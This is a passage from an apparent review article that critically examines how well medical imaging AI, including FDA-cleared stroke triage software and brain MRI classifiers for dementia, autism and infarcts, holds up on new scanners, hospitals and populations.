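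The instructions also tell doctors not to use BrainSee if they doubt that its inputs are reliable. A patient with a blurred scan would then have the usual neurological assessment without the score. The FDA accepted BrainSee's modest sensitivity partly because patients it wrongly clears will probably have further check-ups for their memory problems anyway.

The second product, Annalise Enterprise, looks for recent strokes on brain CT scans and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's list. The summary FDA (2026) published with its March clearance describes scans collected consecutively from five American hospital networks. On 977 cases with thin slices, sensitivity ranged from 84.5% to 89.2% and specificity from 84.1% to 93.1%, depending on the threshold.

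Consecutive collection makes it harder to pick only easy cases, but the summary does not report how many scans the software could not process or the reviewers could not read. The software also selects which image series to analyse, and the summary omits how often the software found none suitable. Rapid NCCT Stroke, the older product used for comparison, lists excessive movement as a reason not to use it.

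Labelling rules partly address the problem. Under requirements for triage software reproduced by Innolitics, manufacturers must describe situations in which a product may fail, such as when image quality is poor. Hospitals can learn from such a warning that failures can happen, but not how often to expect them.

The effect on patients depends on how the hospital uses the software. With Annalise Enterprise, "No cases are removed from the worklist", so a radiologist still reads a scan that the software cannot analyse, and the patient loses only the chance of an earlier reading. That can matter in a stroke, because doctors can give the standard clot-dissolving drug only within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. Unless the software reports failures separately, a missing alert could mean either that it found no stroke or that it never analysed the scan.

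## Classifiers tested on new scanners and populations

A classifier that stayed accurate on unfamiliar scanners and patients would have to decline fewer scans. Developers tried several ways to maintain this accuracy in 2025 and 2026, but they tested most of them on research cohorts rather than routine scans.

### A model that also reads test scores

In *LoV3D*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used ADNI data to train a model that takes a T1-weighted scan and a text prompt about the patient. The model joins an image network to a large language model and writes a short report with one of three diagnoses: normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or dementia. They then applied it without retraining to two outside research cohorts, MIRIAD from London and AIBL from Australia.

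| | ADNI, held back | MIRIAD | AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 258 | 69 | 621 |
| Scans | 479 | 523 | 989 |
| Diagnoses in the cohort | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 95.4% | 82.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | Not given | 93.2% | 74.2% |

In MIRIAD, the model correctly classified all 346 scans of people with dementia but misclassified 24 of the 177 control scans, for a specificity of about 86%. The control scans came from 23 people, an average of almost eight each, so three or four people could account for all 24 errors. If each control had been scanned once and the model had misclassified three of them, specificity would be 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 97%. All the scans also came from a single 1.5 T scanner, and AVRA's results at two European centres showed that performance can vary a lot depending on which new scanner a team tests.

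The model labelled all 24 of those control scans as MCI, a category that MIRIAD does not have, and Jiang and colleagues counted these labels as errors. In a two-way test on ADNI, they had counted MCI labels as normal, and by that rule the model would have scored 100% on MIRIAD. A near-perfect result under either rule suggests that telling established Alzheimer's disease from good health is too easy a task to show much about how the model would perform in a memory clinic, where many patients fall in between.

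AIBL was a harder test because it includes people with MCI. Balanced accuracy was almost nine percentage points below plain accuracy, so the model did worse on the less common diagnoses. It classified 87.2% of follow-up scans correctly but only 80.4% of first scans, which are more like a new patient's scan. It confused normal cognition with dementia in only two of the 989 scans.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the images, because the prompt includes a memory and thinking test (the MMSE) and a clinician's rating of dementia severity (the CDR), both closely tied to how doctors diagnose dementia. On ADNI, an image network of the same design without the prompt was only 58.9% accurate in the three-way diagnosis. The scores don't depend on the scanner, so the model could transfer well even if it handled unfamiliar scans badly. Jiang and colleagues instead take the results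 on the outside cohorts as a sign that the model learned anatomy that looks the same on any scanner. MIRIAD offers some support for their view, because few cognitive scores were available there. Running the model on AIBL without the scores, and then without the scans, would show how much each contributes.

The team kept only ADNI scans with complete FreeSurfer measurements, which left 4,997 of 8,114 scans (62%). FreeSurfer can fail on poor images, so this step may have removed some poor scans, though measurements can be missing for other reasons. The team reports no quality exclusions in MIRIAD or AIBL. It used 621 people from AIBL and does not explain why the two earlier studies in its comparison used 661.

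### Learning from the scanner's own settings

Hospitals store each scan in a DICOM file, which also records details such as the scanner model, field strength and pulse timings. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) uses these details to separate a brain's anatomy from the way a scanner displays it. The dataset contains 169,634 scans of 40,005 patients from two London hospital trusts.

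They first sorted the scans into 1,415 groups with nearly identical settings. One network converted each image into a list of numbers, and another converted a written description of the settings into a list of the same length. Training made lists from the same group similar and lists from different groups dissimilar, by minimising this quantity for each list i:

loss = −average over matching lists p of log[e^(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) ÷ sum over all other lists a of e^(zᵢ·zₐ/τ)]

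Here zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar two lists are, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the most similar ones. Each group contains many different people, so the network can succeed only by recording the settings and leaving out the anatomy.

Another network learned to produce an anatomical map with as little scanner-dependent contrast as possible. The team trained it on scans from patients who had two or more types of MRI scan in one session. The software had to combine the map from one scan with the settings from another to reproduce the second scan. After training, the software can redraw a scan as if a different machine had made it.

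The team tested the method on ten healthy volunteers who had each been scanned at several sites on GE, Philips and Siemens machines. Because the people were the same everywhere, any difference between sites had to come from the scanning. A classifier identified the site 79% of the time from the original images and 42% of the time from the harmonised ones. Guessing would be right 33% of the time if the classifier was choosing among three manufacturers. A network that estimated age from the scans had an average error of 8.8 years before harmonisation and 8.9 years after. The team concludes that the method preserved biological information, but this evidence is weak because an error of almost nine years may be little better than guessing the volunteers' average age.

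Diagnosis improved less. Avci and colleagues trained an Alzheimer's classifier on ADNI scans of 1,042 people taken on Siemens machines and tested it on scans of 260 people taken on GE machines. Balanced accuracy was 60% with ordinary scans and 65% with anatomical maps, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain on held-back Siemens scans was larger, at about 12%, and significant. The maps may therefore have made the disease easier to learn in general without helping the classifier much with scans from a different manufacturer. The methods section doesn't mention excluding poor-quality scans from either test.

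The team acknowledges that the method only partially separates disease from scanner effects, so harmonisation could alter signs of illness. The network might be more immediately useful for sorting hospital archives, because it can detect files whose recorded settings do not match the image, with an AUC of about 0.98 or higher for severe errors. After the team added a layer trained on simulated artefacts, the network also recognised movement in 148 scans from a controlled experiment, with an AUC of 0.98.

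### Aligning scans with other evidence of disease

In *PANDA*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) changed how the classifier learned and left the images unchanged. They used ADNI scans of 297 people with Alzheimer's disease and 724 controls. Field strength was a potential shortcut because 40% of the patients but only 21% of the controls had 1.5 T scans. Labelling everyone with a 1.5 T scan as a patient would give a balanced accuracy of 59%. A network trained on the scans alone seemed to use this shortcut. It mislabelled 52% of controls scanned at 1.5 T, compared with 14% of those scanned at 3 T.

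PANDA draws on three kinds of data that do not depend on the MRI scanner: cognitive scores, PET scans of the brain's sugar use, and measurements of handwriting. Training has two stages:

- Separate networks convert each kind of data into a list of 256 numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. For each kind, the team averages the points for patients and the points for controls. These averages, called prototypes, then stay fixed.
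- The MRI network trains on everyone's scans. It learns to give the right diagnosis and also to place each scan near the prototypes for the correct group.

The second stage converts closeness to the prototypes into a probability:

probability of disease = e^(p·μ₁/τ) ÷ (e^(p·μ₁/τ) + e^(p·μ₀/τ))

Here p is the scan's point, μ₁ and μ₀ are the patient and control prototypes, and τ is 0.07. If the scan has a similarity of 0.2 to the patient prototype and 0.1 to the control prototype, the probability that it belongs to the patient group is 81%. Training penalises the network when it gives the correct group a low probability.

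Only 378 of the 844 people in the training data had all the cognitive scores, and fewer had PET scans. The handwriting data came from 174 people in an unrelated study. The method still works with these gaps because it uses only the group averages. Once trained, the classifier uses the MRI scan alone.

| Training | AUC | AUC at 1.5 T | Controls mislabelled at 1.5 T | Controls mislabelled at 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
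| MRI only | 0.789 | 0.695 | 52.2% | 14.1% |
| With cognitive scores | 0.790 | 0.703 | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| With scores and PET | 0.851 | 0.736 | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| With scores, PET and handwriting | 0.868 | 0.783 | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Stronger network, MRI only | 0.881 | 0.800 | 33.3% | 8.7% |
| Stronger network, all three | 0.893 | 0.816 | 18.0% | 4.0% |

Cognitive scores alone cut the false-positive rate at 1.5 T from 52% to 27%, a difference of about nine people, since the test set had only 37 controls at that field strength. The AUC hardly changed, and overall sensitivity fell from 63% to 56%. The classifier was mostly just diagnosing fewer people, whether or not they were patients. With all three kinds of data, it improved, as sensitivity rose to 68% while false positives fell.

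Choosing a better network raised the AUC more than PANDA did. On the stronger network, PANDA added only 0.012 to the AUC, though it still cut false positives at 1.5 T by almost half. It is unclear why handwriting should help a network classify brain scans. Bhat and colleagues suggest that any two well-separated prototypes can give the network a useful target. Replacing the handwriting prototypes with two arbitrary distant points would test this.

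The training and test data both came from ADNI and the same kinds of scanner, so the results do not show how PANDA would perform at a new hospital. The team chose the best-quality scan from each person's earliest available visit and excluded scans it considered anomalous, but did not report how many it excluded. This selection would have under-represented any faults more common on older 1.5 T machines in the test.

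### Correcting brain volumes on unseen scanners

Neuroharmony (Garcia-Dias et al., 2020) can correct brain volumes from a scanner absent from its training data, which ComBat cannot. It predicts the correction from image-quality measurements that software can calculate for any scan. Because brain shrinkage also affects some of those measurements, a version trained only on healthy people could treat the effects of disease as scanner effects and remove part of them.

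In *A Machine Learning Model to Harmonize Volumetric Brain MRI Data*, Archetti, Venkatraghavan and colleagues (2025) added each person's cognitive status to a model that harmonizes brain volumes across scanners. They used data from 20,864 people in 11 cohorts, scanned on 43 machines, according to RSNA's *Machine Learning Tool Harmonizes MRI Data in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*. The new version made volumes from different scanners agree better than two alternatives did, especially on scanners left out of training, and preserved more of the difference between healthy and impaired people. One alternative was trained only on people without cognitive impairment, and the other was trained on both groups but did not account for cognitive status.

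These results concern brain volumes, not diagnostic accuracy. If the software needs a patient's cognitive status to correct the volumes, a classifier that used the corrected volumes would be using information about the diagnosis it is meant to predict, as happened with ComBat in the Parkinson's data of Saqib and Horovitz. The tool would suit a doctor who already knows that a patient is impaired and wants to measure change between two scanners. Sven Haller, a neuroradiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, warned that a tool that removes signs of disease could do more harm than good. Archetti told RSNA that no current method can completely separate scanner effects from signs of disease. RSNA's account does not give the number of scans excluded for poor quality.

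### When lesion size matters more than the scanner

A program can fail mainly for reasons other than an unfamiliar scanner. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) compared programs that learn what healthy brains look like and then mark anything unusual. They trained the programs on 2,976 T1-weighted scans of healthy people from six scanners. The tests included scans with strokes, tumours, multiple sclerosis and small areas of white-matter damage.

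To separate the effects of scanner and lesion size, the team divided a large collection of stroke scans into four groups by total lesion volume. Within each group, they compared scanners that had appeared in the training data with scanners that had not. Lesion volume significantly affected how well every program's outlines matched an expert's. The scanner had a significant overall effect on only two programs, Disyre and ANDi, but these were the best performers on the full benchmark.

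The programs scored worse on unfamiliar scanners than on familiar ones, and the gap was widest for large strokes. It was narrower for small strokes because the programs found these poorly on every scanner, which left their scores little room to fall. A hospital whose patients have smaller lesions could get worse results than the developers did even with an identical machine, and an evaluator who compared only the overall scores might blame the scanner.

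False alarms in healthy people varied with the scanner and with the person's age and sex. Most programs did worst on a group of 1.5 T scans, which Frotscher and colleagues attribute to lower image quality and to the small number of 1.5 T scans in training. On scans from a study of ageing, every program marked more healthy tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger ones, and in men than in women. The team reports excluding one scan because software failed to remove the skull. When a large lesion made that step unreliable, they used a second skull-removal program, which kept difficult cases in the test.

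### An autism classifier in other countries and age groups

A change of population usually comes with a change of scanner, as it did in *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* (Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a classifier on functional MRI scans of 180 autistic and 550 non-autistic Japanese adults. It selected a small number of useful brain connections from 71,631. They then tested it on four other groups. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a program that labels everyone non-autistic.

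| Test group | Autistic | Not autistic | AUC | Accuracy | Everyone labelled non-autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese adults | 22 | 38 | 0.81 | 78% | 63% |
| American and Belgian adults | 54 | 67 | 0.70 | 62% | 55% |
| Adolescents | 121 | 132 | 0.71 | 66% | 52% |
| Children | 119 | 202 | 0.66 | 61% | 63% |

These figures are probably too high because the team included the diagnosis among the covariates when harmonising each test group with ComBat, which can leak the diagnosis into the data. Without harmonisation, the AUC was 0.73 (67% accuracy) for the Japanese adults and 0.64 (60% accuracy) for the American and Belgian adults. Itahashi and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that harmonisation is necessary, but removing a leak would cause the same drop. It is safer to conclude that the classifier carried over only weakly to other countries. The main paper gives no unharmonised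 results for children and adolescents.

The lower accuracy abroad could reflect differences in ancestry, culture, diagnostic practice or equipment. The Japanese test was also less independent than the foreign one, because its scans came from Showa University, which had also supplied training data. The team removed individual frames with more than 0.5 mm of movement. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 depression network, developed in China, was also only moderately accurate when they tested it in Japan.

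### Pretrained models on routine scans

Large pretrained models such as Neuro-JEPA, often called foundation models, learn mostly from unlabelled scans. This could suit hospitals, which have huge archives but few reliable labels. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that tested 19 such models on routine scans from several Danish hospitals.

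In one task, teams had to detect infarcts, areas of tissue killed by a blocked artery. They adapted their models with only 21 cases from hospitals in India, 13 of them with an infarct. The test used 320 Danish scans, so the country, hospitals and patients were all new. Among the ten teams that pretrained on the same 60,529 scans, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. The best of them beat a network that had no pretraining but was trained on scans like those in the test. Larger models were not reliably better than small ones.

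The test was demanding and the result is encouraging for pretraining, but an AUC of 0.79 is far too low for a hospital to rely on. Success on one task did not predict success on another, as the team with the best infarct detector came close to last in outlining tumours and estimating age.

The organisers also chose equal numbers of scans with and without an infarct. An AUC of 0.79 corresponds roughly to a sensitivity and specificity of 72% each. At those rates, about 72% of positive answers would be correct in the competition, but only about 22% in a hospital where one patient in ten has an infarct.

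Researchers are still working out why pretrained models fail on new data. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (2026), which draws on 17 public datasets, attributes this failure to differences in how the models represent image content across datasets. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that a scan's site can be recovered from such a network before any training, so identifying the site from a pretrained network does not prove that pretraining taught the network to recognise it.

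### Scans from Nigeria

Less than 1% of the world's dementia research data comes from Africa, according to *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four pretrained models on scans from three Nigerian centres, whose scanners had field strengths from 0.3 to 1.5 T. The 88 participants included 31 people with dementia, 22 with Parkinson's disease and 35 healthy controls. The researchers kept each model's features fixed and trained only a final layer to classify participants into the three groups.

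On T1-weighted scans, the four models had balanced accuracies of 33% to 34%, compared with 33% for guessing among three groups. Their best result was 41%, from Neuro-JEPA on FLAIR scans. A network trained from scratch on the Nigerian scans reached 48% using two types of scan together. In heatmaps, this network often appeared to rely on a spot at the edge of the image, which may be a shortcut.

Akinmuleya and colleagues think the most likely cause is the difference between these scans and the mostly Western ones used in pretraining. But the controls were 34 years old on average and the people with dementia were 65, so their brains should have looked very different. If ages in each group follow a bell curve, labelling everyone over about 49 as having dementia would give a balanced accuracy of about 58%. For models that could not exploit even this difference, it is at least as plausible that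 the final layer had too few examples to learn from, or that the team trained it badly. Fine-tuning the whole model, or training the final layer on an equally small Western sample, would help show which explanation is right.

The team made the test easier in one respect by using software to pick the scan with the best image quality when a person had several of the same type. Only controls had missing scans. Nine of them had no T1-weighted scan, so the test included every patient but only about three-quarters of the controls.

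These models did not work on this small Nigerian sample with this form of training, but the study cannot show whether ancestry affects accuracy. The sample also differed from the pretraining data in scanner, field strength, age and probably disease severity. To isolate the effect of ancestry, researchers would need to compare people of similar age and disease severity from different ancestry groups, scanned on the same machines, and report sensitivity and specificity for each group.
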